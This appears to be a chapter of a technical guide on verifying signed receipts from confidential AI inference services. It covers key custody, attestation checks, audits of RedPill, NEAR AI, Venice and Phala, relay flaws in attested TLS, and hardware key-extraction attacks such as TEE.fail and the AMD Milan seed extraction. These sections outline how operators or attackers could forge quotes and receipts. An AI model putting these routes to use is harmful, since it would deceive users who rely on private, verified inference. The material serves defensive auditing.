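The alternative to a signing key is a new quote for every answer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* compares the two on a server with TDX and an H100. In one test, two to six parties each submitted a private set of documents, and a model identified the topics the sets had in common. With a TDX quote for every signed statement, attestation took 9.2 to 10.9 milliseconds per party with two parties and 6.1 to 6.6 with six. With a signing key attested once, it took 0.42 to 0.62 milliseconds.

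The paper also gives 7.2 to 8.5 milliseconds for the signing key in a test with three parties. That range sits between its own figures for two and six parties with hardware quotes, so the label is probably a mistake. The number of statements per party fell from about 2.3 to 1.4 as parties joined, because they shared the statements about the model's output. Dividing the cost by the number of statements gives

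9.2 / 2.3 ≈ 4.0 milliseconds to 6.6 / 1.4 ≈ 4.7 milliseconds

for one quote.

In a question-answering test, the quotes added 0.07 to 0.13% to the running time and the signing key added 0.003 to 0.005%. The signing key adds less than a twentieth as much time, but few users would notice the 5 milliseconds a quote adds to an answer that takes several seconds. A server that makes one quote at a time could produce over 200 per second. That is enough to sign whole answers, but not to sign every token for 64 users who each receive 50 tokens per second, which would take 3,200 signatures per second.

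Avoiding a new quote for each answer saves more work in collecting and checking evidence than in generating the quote itself. With a new quote each time, the verifier has to check Intel's certificates and revocation lists for every answer. *OpenPcc* found that collecting the evidence can take two seconds if it also includes the GPU.

If every answer gets its own quote, there is no signing key to steal. An intruder in the virtual machine could still request quotes for false answers, but only while inside. An intruder who copies a signing key can keep forging receipts on any computer after leaving, until verifiers stop accepting the key.

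*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* also proposes batching, which uses a hash tree like the ones for model weights. Each leaf is the hash of one party's statement, and a single quote covers the root. With four parties and leaves L_A to L_D,

root = h(h(L_A ‖ L_B) ‖ h(L_C ‖ L_D)).

Party C receives L_D and h(L_A ‖ L_B) along with its own leaf. It can recompute the root from these and compare it with the quote. It learns nothing about the other parties' answers as long as each leaf includes a random salt to prevent guessing.

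For a batch of 1,000 answers, each user needs ten extra hashes, or 320 bytes. Each user's nonce has to go into that user's leaf, because the quote contains only the root. Users also have to wait for the software to close the batch. If it closes one every second, the receipt can arrive up to a second after the answer. That delay is acceptable for an audit trail but awkward for software that must check the receipt before acting on an answer.

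### Keys that must survive a restart

Bednar (2026) notes in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* that a key held only in the TEE's memory disappears when the machine restarts. This is good for many services because they get a new key and a new quote at the next start, and nobody has to store a private key.

Giving each server its own key becomes inconvenient with a hundred servers, because the verifier has to match every receipt with the quote of the server that signed it. Customers may prefer to record one public key and keep it for a year. A private key that serves many machines or survives a restart has to come from outside the TEE, and whoever decides which software may have it can get receipts forged.

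In attestation-gated release, a key broker holds the key. It sends a nonce to the virtual machine, checks the evidence that comes back, and releases the key only if the measurements match its policy. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes this process for encrypted model weights. The model provider encrypts the weights and writes the policy, while the software supplier and the platform operator register the reference values. The virtual machine gathers evidence about the CPU, the GPU and the workload before it gets the key.

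The model provider in that design wants to stop the operator from copying its weights, so it has good reason to write a strict policy. A signing key needs different parties to control its release, because a laboratory that serves its own model is both model provider and operator, and could approve software that signs whatever the laboratory likes. Even when the two companies are separate, an operator that can add a reference value alone can register its own altered software and receive the key.

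The broker must also know which program is requesting the key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains why this is difficult in *C8s*, the company's system for clusters. A C8s attestation covers everything a server loads at launch, but the containers start later. Two containers on one server therefore have the same attestation, and a broker that relied on it alone would give either of them the other's secrets. Confidential AI had to add a separate identity for each workload. Its broker withholds the key if the container image is different, or if the same image is started with different arguments. The arguments matter for receipts because an option such as a debug mode could let the operator use approved software as a signing tool.

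A **key management service** stores keys for many applications over a long period, and can run in a TEE itself. Phala's gateway gets its keys from the key management service in dstack, an open-source framework for running applications in TEEs. The service can release private keys, so anyone who can change its software could obtain them and forge receipts for every application that depends on it. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a walkthrough of dstack, says updates to the key management service need several signatures.

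An outsider can't easily confirm that Phala's own service keeps the signing key from its operator. Andrew Miller, who runs a public registry of attested AI services, reports that the service uses mutable image tags and has neither an upgrade log nor a third-party review. Miller also examined NEAR AI, another provider, in *Is private inference real yet?*. NEAR AI's key management service has a public record on a blockchain, but all four fields that should describe the service were empty, so nobody could trace where its root key came from.

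**Hardware security modules.** A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that holds a key and signs with it on request. The key never enters the server's memory, so an intruder in the virtual machine can't copy it. But the module doesn't run the model and can't recognise a false receipt. It signs for any program with valid credentials, and its administrator can issue more credentials. If the operator administers the module, its signatures prove no more than the operator's own. An auditor could administer it instead and give credentials only to virtual machines that pass attestation. The auditor could also compare the module's count of signatures with the sequence numbers on the receipts, which would expose any extra signatures.

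**Threshold custody.** The key can also be split into shares held by different organisations, so that signing requires, for example, any three of five. Each organisation checks the virtual machine's quote before taking part. The operator would need to persuade or deceive three of them to get altered software approved. This suits treaties, where rival states could hold shares, though a state whose share is essential could halt all receipts by refusing to sign.

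The long-lived key can certify short-lived ones, so the five organisations don't have to help sign every chat answer, which would be slow. Each virtual machine makes its own signing key at startup. The shareholders check the machine's quote and together sign a certificate for the new key, and the certificate expires within hours. The same method works with a hardware security module or a key management service. Customers then have to remember only one public key, and the private keys that sign answers never leave their TEEs. Phala's *Attestation* describes an earlier version of Phala's format that had part of this method, in which a stable identity key signed each keyset.

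### How custody fails without breaking a chip

dstack comes with two kinds of operating system image. Production images have no remote login, while development images let an administrator log in over SSH, the standard tool for controlling a remote computer. Phala's *Enable SSH access* says that Phala copies a customer's saved login keys into each new virtual machine when it first starts. It tells customers to switch to a production image when they finish debugging.

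On 5 May 2026, Miller found that models RedPill offered under Phala's name were running on development images, which included an SSH server and debugging tools. The configuration accepted a login key from the operator, and a startup script authorized that key to log in as root, the account with full control of the machine. Miller knows the software well, since the project's code repository, Dstack-TEE, lists an Andrew Miller among the original contributors.

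Miller says the problem affects every RedPill model with "phala" in its name, but the registry's table lists four of the six such models as relayed to other hosts. The finding applies most clearly to the other two, gpt-oss-20b and qwen-2.5-7b-instruct. Both passed the registry's automated checks of the nonce, TDX quote, key binding and GPU attestation.

An operator who logs in as root can read the signing key from the serving software's memory and copy it to a laptop. The operator can then write any answer by hand and sign a receipt for it, and the receipt will match a valid quote from a genuine Intel processor. A verifier can identify the development image and the script that installs the login key from the measurements, but can't tell whether the operator supplied a key, so a careful verifier has to reject the image outright.

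Miller notes that RedPill could close this route by switching to the production image, with no other configuration changes, but had not done so. Neither RedPill nor Phala seems to have responded publicly. Phala had strengthened its attestation checks in January and February 2026, before the finding. According to its *Security audit*, Phala removed a terminal program from its production image after an earlier audit, but that doesn't help a service that boots the development image. By November, RedPill was sending other companies the requests for the five models that NanoGPT listed, so the finding may no longer apply to the models on sale, though this doesn't show that anyone replaced the images.

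In August 2026, Bednar audited the encrypted service of Venice, an AI company whose requests pass through a different gateway that Phala operates. Like RedPill, that gateway ran a development image, and again the attestation couldn't show whether somebody had inserted a root login key.

#### Inputs that the quote doesn't cover

An operator that can influence what the approved software loads doesn't need a login. Trail of Bits found that the hardware took its measurements before WhatsApp's system read environment variables, which are settings passed to a program when it starts. One such variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load an extra library into a program. A dishonest employee could have used it to run hostile code alongside the approved software without changing the attestation. In a service that signs receipts, that code could read the signing key.

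The tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system were also missing from the measurements. A malicious host could have used them to present a fake device, and the virtual machine would have let that device read protected memory. Meta now restricts the environment variables and verifies the tables during startup. The audit found 28 problems, eight of them severe. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed with written reasons.

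Mutable image tags cause a similar gap. A tag is a label, such as "latest", that a publisher can move to a new container image. If the measured configuration identifies an image only by its tag, somebody can change the software without changing the compose hash. The configuration should identify the image by its hash instead.

Even when the source code version is fixed, the program that runs may vary. Bednar found that Venice's gateway compiled its program at each start and reused files from a cache that survived restarts. The gateway's documentation describes a script that installs a compiler if none is present and then builds the program from source. The compose hash can identify the source, but not the compiler or the cached files, which also determine what runs. For production, the documentation recommends an image whose hash also covers the compiler.

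The same gateway has an administrator interface that can replace its list of model servers while it is running. That list also sets which server software the gateway accepts and which root keys it trusts for the servers' key management service. An operator with the administrator's password could therefore approve its own model server without changing the gateway's measurement. The documentation describes the gateway as a developer preview that still needs some work before production.

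#### Upgrades that nobody reviews

Legitimate upgrades also change the measurement, so verifiers have to accept new reference values. If their software simply downloads the latest value from the operator, the operator can get any version accepted. A public log of approved versions helps, because the operator can't show one version to an auditor and another to everyone else without leaving a record. According to Miller, NEAR AI publishes changes to its compose hashes on a blockchain.

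A log reveals a bad upgrade only if somebody reads it. The client software that Miller uses with NEAR AI rejects a new version until a person has reviewed and accepted it. This is safer, but the service stops working for those users whenever the review is late, and urgent security fixes have to wait too. A builder could let a short list of reviewers approve emergency fixes, provided the operator can't appoint them.

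### Replacing keys before and after a theft

Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's attestation reports originally contained no nonce, so someone who once stole a server's connection keys could have presented the server's old report indefinitely from a machine anywhere. Meta fixed this by including a random number from the connection in each report.

A nonce gives receipts less protection while the stolen key remains in use. The thief can forward the user's nonce to the genuine machine, get a fresh quote for the same public key, and then sign a false receipt with the copied private key. Only retiring the key stops this, so signing keys should have short lives. For keys made in the TEE, a new one costs about 5 milliseconds for the TDX quote. Even if the software also spends two seconds on fresh GPU evidence, replacing the key every hour takes

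2 / 3,600 ≈ 0.06%

of the machine's time.

A key management service that returns the same key at every start removes this protection. If the operator of a service like RedPill replaced a development image with a production one, any copy of the key made earlier would still work. The service should issue a new key whenever the approved software changes, and verifiers should reject receipts signed with the old key after the change.

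Key rotation makes it harder to use old receipts as evidence. Phala's published example of a keyset expires on 21 November 2026, and Phala instructs verifiers to confirm that the expiry time is in the future. That works for a live check, but an auditor checking a receipt a year later should instead confirm that the key was valid when the software signed it. The auditor needs an outside log to establish that time, because someone who stole an expired key could use it to sign a receipt with an old date.

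The auditor also needs the old keyset and its quote, because the keyset digest changes with every renewal. In NanoGPT's tests, RedPill's receipts were gone within a day. Customers should save the receipt, the keyset, the quote and the certificates together as soon as the answer arrives.

### Choosing a signature scheme

Ed25519 is a sensible default for receipts today. Its signatures are 64 bytes long, and software can make thousands per second. It also avoids a weakness of ECDSA, an older elliptic-curve scheme. Standard ECDSA needs a new secret random number for every signature, and two signatures made with the same number reveal the private key. Ed25519 calculates the number from the key and the message, so a faulty random number generator can't leak an existing key in this way.

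A large enough quantum computer could break both. In 2024, the US standards agency NIST published ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist such computers. Its signatures are much longer, and it has three security levels. The table shows how each level would affect the size of the 599-byte receipt that Tsyrulnikov tested, and of a 400-token answer with a signature after every 50 tokens.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Whole receipt | Eight signatures in a stream |
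|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | 599 bytes | 512 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 2,955 bytes | 19,360 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | 3,844 bytes | 26,472 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 5,162 bytes | 37,016 bytes |

A chat service can easily handle a 4 KB receipt. Streaming adds more data, since eight ML-DSA-65 signatures take up about 13 times as much space as the 2 KB answer they protect. Signing only at the end avoids most of this overhead but leaves an interrupted answer unsigned. Batching with a hash tree also helps an auditor who stores many receipts, because one long signature on the root covers the whole batch. The longer public key is not a problem for the quote, because the report data contains only a hash.

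NIST's draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2024) would disallow both Ed25519 and ECDSA after 2035. A builder can prepare now by having the software sign each receipt with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA. Verifiers can then require both signatures, so that a forger has to break two unrelated schemes. Phala's keyset makes this easy to add because it can list several keys and names the algorithm for each. RedPill already returns an older ECDSA signature alongside its new Ed25519 receipts, but it does so to support older software. The gateway's documentation shows that Chutes, one of the companies behind the gateway, encrypts its traffic with a post-quantum method. The gateway's receipts, however, have no post-quantum signature.

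Switching the receipt's signature to ML-DSA does not protect the TDX quote that attests the signing key. TDX quotes have so far used ECDSA, and an attacker who could forge those signatures could attest its own ML-DSA key. Only Intel can change how its quotes are signed. In the meantime, a service can send hashes of its receipts and quotes to an outside log as it makes them. If one of the signature schemes is later broken, the log will not contain the hash of a forged, backdated receipt.

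## Checking a signed answer step by step

In the running example, the user now has a 400-token answer, a receipt, a TDX quote and a report from the H100. A verifier that skips one check can accept a forgery that passes all the others. The procedure has eight steps. The user's software should finish the first five before it sends a private prompt, because they establish which software will read the prompt.

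1. Send a nonce. The user's software picks 32 random bytes and asks the server for evidence that includes them. Without this step, the operator can replay an old quote from before it changed the software.
2. Check the quote's signature, certificate chain and patch status. The certificates must lead to a copy of Intel's root certificate that the verifier already has, and Intel must not have revoked any of them. If the verifier skips the signature or the chain, the operator can write the quote itself. If the verifier ignores the patch status, the operator can use old firmware with a known flaw and may be able to read the signing key.
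3. Compare the measurements with reference values, and reject a virtual machine in debug mode. Otherwise the operator can run its own program in a genuine confidential virtual machine and have it sign anything.
4. Recompute the report data, which in the example is SHA-256(nonce ‖ public signing key ‖ SHA-256(GPU report)), and compare it with the quote. Otherwise the operator can show a quote from an honest machine and sign with a key of its own.
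5. Check the GPU's report. Its certificates must lead to NVIDIA, its measurements must match, and its nonce must derive from the verifier's. Otherwise the operator could use a GPU outside confidential-computing mode and overwrite the weights after the software has hashed them. The risk is smaller if the measured software itself refuses to use such a GPU.
6. Verify the receipt's signature with the public key from step 4, and check the receipt's nonce and its hashes of the quote and GPU report. Without the signature check, anyone between the server and the user can write a receipt.
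7. Recompute the request and response hashes. Otherwise the operator can put a different prompt through the approved software with the same nonce, and attach that receipt to an answer it wrote by hand.
8. Compare the model hash with the hash of the published manifest. Otherwise the operator can load a cheaper model into the approved software.

If the operator loads its 4-bit copy before the prompt arrives on 1 December, only step 8 fails. Steps 1 to 7 succeed because the chips are genuine and the approved software has hashed the real prompt and the real answer. If the operator alters the loader to write the expected model hash, the measurement changes and step 3 fails. If it then borrows a quote from a second machine with the unaltered loader, step 4 fails because that quote commits to the second machine's key.

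An auditor who receives the same files a year later has to check the patch status against both Intel's December 2026 list and the current one, because researchers may since have found a flaw in firmware that was up to date at the time. None of the eight steps detects a quote that somebody forged by attacking the hardware, as De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues did in *DDRop* (2026).

### Checks that software leaves out

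Most users will run somebody else's verification software, which may perform only some of these steps. In the July version of AIR, *AIR v1* (2026), an AIR Receipt Validator checks a receipt's signature, structure and contents, while a RATS Verifier checks the hardware evidence. A program can therefore correctly report that an AIR receipt is valid without having checked the hardware evidence.

Step 3 is easy to do badly on TDX, where four registers record what loads after the firmware. Each new event eᵢ updates a register from its old value rᵢ₋₁ to

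rᵢ = SHA-384(rᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ).

The operator supplies the list of events, so the verifier has to replay the list and compare the final value with the register in the quote. Only reading the list would mean trusting whatever the operator wrote. Phala's instructions include this replay, but its developer kit doesn't check whether the operating system is a production or a development image. Phala tells users who want that check to run a separate verifier. The login route that Miller found on RedPill depended on a development image.

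Software can also read evidence without verifying it. Miller reports that Phala's *private-ai-verifier* decodes the signed tokens from Intel and NVIDIA with the signature check switched off. If the verifier collected the token directly from NVIDIA over a secure connection, the token is probably genuine. If the service under test passed it along, the operator could have forged a token showing that the GPU passed every check. Miller's registry of attested services inherits this weakness, so its GPU results deserve some caution. Chutes' *Private inference* warns customers not to claim attestation when their software has only parsed the evidence.

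Step 7 needs the exact bytes. For a streamed answer, Phala hashes the whole stream in order, including the packaging around each piece, which Sharif's design leaves out. The client must therefore save the raw stream before other software reformats it. Phala also warns that sorting a JSON file's fields with jq, a common command-line tool, doesn't reliably produce the standard form that the hashes require. These mistakes make genuine receipts fail, which is safer than letting forged ones pass, but users who see many false alarms may stop checking.

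Older clients may not check enough to detect a replayed answer. Phala's *Signature* describes a format, kept for compatibility, that signs only the request hash and the response hash, joined by a colon. If a user sends exactly the same request twice, the operator can return the first answer again with its old signature. A client can avoid this by checking the full receipt, which the service also supplies.

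### Which machine signed

In the running example, the software that signs the receipt also controls the GPU. In many commercial services, a gateway signs the receipt and the model runs elsewhere. Phala states that its attestation report describes its gateway but not every upstream model server. According to Phala's *Private Inference*, those servers may belong to Phala or to companies such as NEAR AI, Tinfoil and Chutes, and the receipt has the same format whichever route a request takes.

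If one of those companies ran a 4-bit copy, an honest gateway would sign a receipt for the answer it received, and the gateway's own evidence would pass. The verifier therefore has to repeat the hardware and software checks for the model server. Phala's receipts refer to a "session", a record of the evidence that the gateway collected about that server. The verifier fetches the full record, recomputes its hash, checks the evidence inside and confirms that the answer falls within the session's validity period. Phala says that a receipt's entry about the upstream check is, by itself, only an assertion by the gateway, and that the available evidence varies by provider. Phala's list of checks doesn't include comparing a hash of the weights, so a user who completes the list still hasn't done step 8.

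A gateway also adds machines that handle the prompt in plaintext. In Venice's encrypted service, as Bednar describes it, the user's software encrypts the prompt to a key in the gateway's TDX attestation. The gateway decrypts the prompt and forwards it to an attested router, which sends it to a GPU machine. The gateway checks the next machine's attestation and ties the connection to the key in that attestation.

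NEAR AI's model servers can sign answers themselves. The open-source project bitrouter has a verifier that checks the model server's quote directly instead of trusting NEAR AI's gateway. The verifier recovers the signer's address from the signature on an answer and compares it with the address attested in the quote. However, the gateway rewrites the JSON around each message, which changes the bytes, so the hashes no longer match. bitrouter therefore requires customers who want a checkable signature to call the model server directly.

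NEAR AI's *nearai cloud verifier* can also test the gateway. It checks that the gateway's report data commits to a certificate, then compares that certificate with the one the live server presents. Passing both checks shows that the connection ends in the attested gateway, but not which model answered. NEAR AI offers a separate report on the model, with evidence from Intel and NVIDIA. NEAR AI concedes that users previously had to verify its service mainly through NEAR AI itself, and it has added Intel Trust Authority as an independent verifier.

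Tinfoil relies on an attested connection. The client fetches an AMD attestation from the server and then connects only to the machine that the attestation describes. As with *OpenPcc*, the user has no signed statement to show an auditor. In a dispute, a signature from the model server is the best evidence of the three, because the auditor has to check only the software on the machine that signed the answer and can ignore whatever relayed it.

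### A public registry of attested services

Few customers will do all this themselves. Miller's registry tests several services for them every day at 13:17 UTC. A script requests evidence for each model, runs the checks, saves the results and updates a public page. Anyone can download the code and repeat a test. The page has columns for seven checks:

- the nonce
- the TDX quote
- the link between the report data and the key
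- the GPU
- the match between the key and the signer's address
- the compose hash
- the machine behind the gateway

An eighth column gives the overall result. Miller then adds a verdict based on things the script can't test, such as backdoors and how the service handles upgrades. Stage 0 means the service falls short on these, and Stage 1 means it meets the registry's basic standard. The table summarises the page as it stood in May 2026.

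| Service | Models or endpoints | Automated results | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI | 6 | Four passed every check except the one on the machine behind the gateway, and two returned "not found" | Stage 1, if the customer uses a strict client |
| RedPill | 6 | All passed the nonce, quote and key checks, and four passed the GPU check, but none passed overall | Stage 0 |
| Tinfoil | 6 | Four yielded no results and two failed to connect | Stage 1 |
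| Venice | 4 | One passed overall, two timed out and one had no attestation | Stage 0 to 1 |

Only one of the 22 entries, Venice's GLM-5, passed overall. It has a cross for the machine behind the gateway, although the page says that a model passes only if it meets every check required for its type of service. Tinfoil's row of automated results is blank, but it has a good verdict from an audit, which found that the settings Tinfoil can change don't affect the path of the prompt. The blank row is therefore not evidence of cheating, but it leaves customers without a daily check. By August, Bednar had verified Venice's chain through the second hop, beyond the gateway.

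On 5 May 2026, a customer's request to NEAR AI for DeepSeek-V3.1 went to Qwen3.5-122B-A10B without notice. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, so the substitute was less than a fifth of its size. Miller's client software caught the switch because it requires the answering model's name to match the name in the request.

The switch may have been innocent. NEAR AI's error messages for two other models mentioned "aliases", so the service may have redirected an old name to a newer model. The client caught the switch only because the service reported the substitute's real name. An operator that wanted to deceive its customers would have kept the old name, and only a comparison of model hashes would have exposed the switch.

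Miller also describes a gap in NEAR AI's gateway. In March and April 2026, NEAR AI changed the gateway so that it checks each model server's quote and GPU before sending it work. But NEAR AI had not filled in the gateway's list of approved compose hashes, so the gateway accepted any TDX virtual machine with up-to-date patches. The cheat from step 3 was therefore also possible on the model server behind the gateway. Customers who use Miller's client are protected because the client has its own list of approved hashes for each model.

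### The relay flaw in attested TLS

Several of these services depend on attested TLS, which ties an encrypted connection to a quote. Ordinary TLS, which secures websites, begins with a handshake. The client picks a secret x and sends gˣ, the server picks a secret y and sends gʸ, and both compute the shared secret gˣʸ and derive the encryption keys from it. An eavesdropper who sees only gˣ and gʸ can't compute gˣʸ. The server also signs the handshake with a private key to prove its identity.

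In many versions of attested TLS, the server includes a quote in the handshake. Cocos AI, a platform for confidential computing, fills the quote's report data with

SHA3-512(server's public key ‖ client's nonce).

*TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, explains that the quote authenticates the server's public key, but not the gʸ that determines the encryption keys. Suppose an attacker has copied the server's private key and can intercept the connection. The attacker forwards the client's nonce to the genuine server and receives a certificate with a fresh quote. It sends the client this certificate and its own value, gᶻ, and signs the handshake with the copied key. Every check succeeds, but the client now shares the secret gˣᶻ with the attacker.

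*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) models seven possible contents for the report data in ProVerif, a program that searches a protocol for attacks. The seven are two kinds of client nonce, a value derived from the client's opening message, the server's public key, and three combinations of these. None of the seven prevented a relay. When the report data holds only a nonce, the attacker doesn't even need a stolen key, because nothing in the quote refers to the server's key.

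Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without formal methods and did not find the problem, according to *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026). The US government's National Vulnerability Database published the flaw in Cocos AI on 26 March 2026, and its entry, *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, lists no patch or complete workaround at that date. Most of the developers have since responded, and *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) gives a timeline. Three notices from the tracking service OffSeq give the version numbers for Contrast and Privasys: *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) and *CVE-2026-108269* (2026).

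| System | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 | Developers acknowledged the flaw in February, and version 0.9.0 fixes it |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's trial version | Maintainers archived it on 22 July |
| Contrast, by Edgeless Systems | Notice on 29 July, fix in version 1.16.0 |
| Privasys | Moved attestation to after the handshake on 4 September, with fixed versions for CPU servers, GPU servers and client software |
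| Meta's private AI for WhatsApp | Updated specification, but no fix in the view of Sardar and colleagues |

Sardar and colleagues also consider Contrast still vulnerable. Before version 1.16.0, Contrast accepted a valid quote from any machine, so attackers could use a TEE machine in their own building. Restricting quotes to known machines makes it harder for attackers to find a machine to attack, but it doesn't tie the quote to the connection.

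The flaw's severity depends mostly on how an attacker would get the key. NVD lists physical access, side channels and speculative execution flaws as possible routes. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that when the report data includes the server's certificate, a relay requires a physical attack if the software and processor have no other leaks. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet point to easier routes, such as a bug in the serving software or a key installed from outside the TEE. Phala's gateway uses keys installed from outside.

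Sardar and colleagues rate the Cocos AI flaw at 7.5 out of 10, above every hardware attack in their comparison. That comparison is misleading because an attacker may first need one of those hardware attacks to steal the key. Their count of 14 published notices also includes the original Cocos AI flaw three times under different catalogue numbers, and the notice with the highest score concerns Contrast's checks on container images. The underlying criticism is still sound, because a secure connection shouldn't fail completely when one key leaks.

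The client can detect a relay if the quote depends on a value that only the two ends of the connection can know. After the handshake, each end can derive a value E from the shared secret, and the software in the TEE can fill the report data with a hash of the nonce and E. In a relay, the client and the genuine server each share a different secret with the attacker, so their values of E differ and the client rejects the quote. The client has to wait for this check before it sends a prompt.

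*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) puts the check in the handshake instead. The server attests its gʸ, and the client sends nothing after its opening message until it has verified the evidence. An attacker can forward the genuine gʸ but doesn't know y, so it can't compute the encryption keys even with a stolen certificate key.

### What a relay does to a prompt and a receipt

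Suppose an attacker relays the connection in the running example. The attacker decrypts the user's prompt, opens a separate connection to the genuine machine, and sends it the same prompt and nonce. The machine returns the answer and a receipt, and the attacker forwards both to the user. All eight steps succeed even though the attacker has read the entire conversation, so a valid receipt does not show that the exchange stayed private.

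An attacker who relays the exchange can't change it without detection. An edited prompt won't match the request hash, and an edited answer won't match the response hash. The attacker can still withhold an answer or rerun the prompt, as a dishonest operator can.

This protection has two conditions. The first is that the user's software must get the public signing key from the quote, as in step 4. If it accepts a key merely because it arrived over an attested connection, the attacker can supply its own public key and forge every receipt. A service that offers only an attested connection, as Tinfoil does, has no receipts to check, so a successful relay could change the answers too.

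The attacker must also not have the signing key. An attacker who stole the connection key by reading the virtual machine's memory could probably copy the signing key too. If both keys come from one key management service, as Phala's do, a leak from that service would probably expose both. A builder can limit the damage by generating the signing key inside the TEE, even when the connection key has to come from outside. The user's software can also encrypt the prompt to another key attested by the quote, as it does with Venice, so that a relay can't read the prompt unless the attacker has stolen that key as well.

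## Forging attestations by extracting keys from the hardware

All eight checks rely on the chips' attestation keys being secret. The operator is best placed to extract those keys, because it can open the server, attach equipment to the memory and run any software on the host.

Intel and AMD don't promise to stop key extraction. They designed their TEEs for customers who rent machines in a data centre and rely on its owner to guard them. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) reports that both companies' memory encryption counters passive physical attacks, such as analysing memory chips offline, but doesn't cover active tampering with the connection between processor and memory. That is reasonable for a bank that worries about hackers in a cloud, but a receipt has to expose a dishonest operator, who may be the one guarding the server.

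### TEE.fail and its relatives

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in *TEE.fail*, using a device they built from second-hand parts for under $1,000. It observes the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, the current type. Earlier work had put the price of a similar setup at around $170,000, and they say that a hobbyist could build theirs. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system, which the operator already has.

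Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An observer who can't decrypt the memory can still see when a value repeats, and can sometimes work out what it is.

On Intel machines, this exposed the provisioning key, which Intel certifies and which in turn certifies the attestation key that signs quotes. Anyone who has a provisioning key can certify their own attestation key and then sign any quote, on any computer. Chuang and colleagues attacked a machine with the status "UpToDate", meaning that it had all of Intel's security updates. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, says that the extraction took about 15 minutes. The researchers then forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification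 as "UpToDate".

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as the affected DDR5 platforms, and repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD also plans no mitigations. A verifier therefore can't detect the problem from the patch status in a quote or by scanning for missing updates.

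Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from software in an SEV-SNP virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, though they didn't forge an AMD attestation. This is nearly as bad for receipts, because the operator can leave the approved software running, get a genuine quote for its signing key, and copy the key. The stolen keys were for ECDSA, but Ed25519 keys pass through the same memory, so a builder shouldn't assume they are safer. Frequent replacement of signing keys limits the damage from this kind of theft, but doesn't help against a stolen provisioning key.

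Two attacks disclosed shortly before TEE.fail worked on older Intel servers with DDR4 memory. WireTap also cost under $1,000 and took less than 45 minutes to extract a key for forging SGX quotes. WireTap used a forged quote to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain, and received the secret seed that its nodes share. Battering RAM used a device that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where part of the team worked. The device redirects memory accesses instead of only watching them. Intel (2025) acknowledges that this let the researchers read and write SGX's protected memory, so an operator could use the attack to change a computation as well as steal a key.

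### A GPU report from another computer

Chuang and colleagues took a report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, so they didn't have to break the GPU's attestation. They tried this on two applications built with dstack, the framework behind Phala's services. One hosts programming notebooks and the other is a chat interface for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while the work ran without TEE protection.

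The measured software in the virtual machine normally checks which GPU it is using, but an operator who forges the quote never has to run that software. The GPU's report is still genuine, and the operator only has to pass the verifier's nonce to the other computer.

NVIDIA has nothing to revoke, because the GPU is genuine and hasn't been compromised. Each GPU report identifies the chip it came from, so a verifier could notice if one GPU appeared to produce more answers than it possibly could. An operator could avoid this detection by using one real GPU for each fake server. Direct connections between the CPU and GPU probably wouldn't prevent the forgery either. If the evidence that a GPU is attached reaches the verifier in the CPU's quote, a forger can fake that evidence along with the rest of the quote.

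### The root seed of AMD's EPYC Milan

The operator doesn't need any equipment to attack one older AMD processor, EPYC Milan (the 7003 series), which was the first generation with SEV-SNP. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the secret from which a Milan chip derives its attestation keys.

AMD had designed the keys so that a flaw in old firmware couldn't compromise newer firmware. Each of the chip's updatable layers of firmware has a version number v from 0 to 255. For the first of them, the chip starts from a root seed s and computes

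K_v = h(h(…h(s)…)), with 255 − v applications of the hash h.

Each version's attestation key is derived from a value in a chain of hashes that starts from a secret, s. A thief who gets the value for version 10 can hash it to get the value for version 9, but can't reverse the hash to get the value for version 11. This protection fails if s leaks, because anyone who has s can derive every version's key.

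Shen and Qin used a firmware flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor, and then recovered the seed. They could then forge a report for any firmware version. They assume an attacker who fully controls the host and can reinstall old firmware. This describes the operator, but not a customer who rents one virtual machine.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (12 May 2026) covers the first stage. It says that AMD fixed the flaw in 2021 and that the attack is impossible on Milan firmware from version 1.0.0.3 onwards. The notice also covers the embedded 7003 series and the Threadripper PRO 59x5 WX, a workstation chip that doesn't have the versioned attestation keys. AMD told Shen and Qin in April that the second stage required no action because it depends on the flaw AMD had already disclosed.

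That answer is enough for an owner who wants to protect its own server, but it doesn't help a verifier who suspects the owner. The owner can install the old firmware, extract the seed, and then forge reports that show the newest version. An update can't replace the seed because it is fixed in the hardware. A verifier in this position should refuse receipts from Milan processors, the only generation on which Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack.

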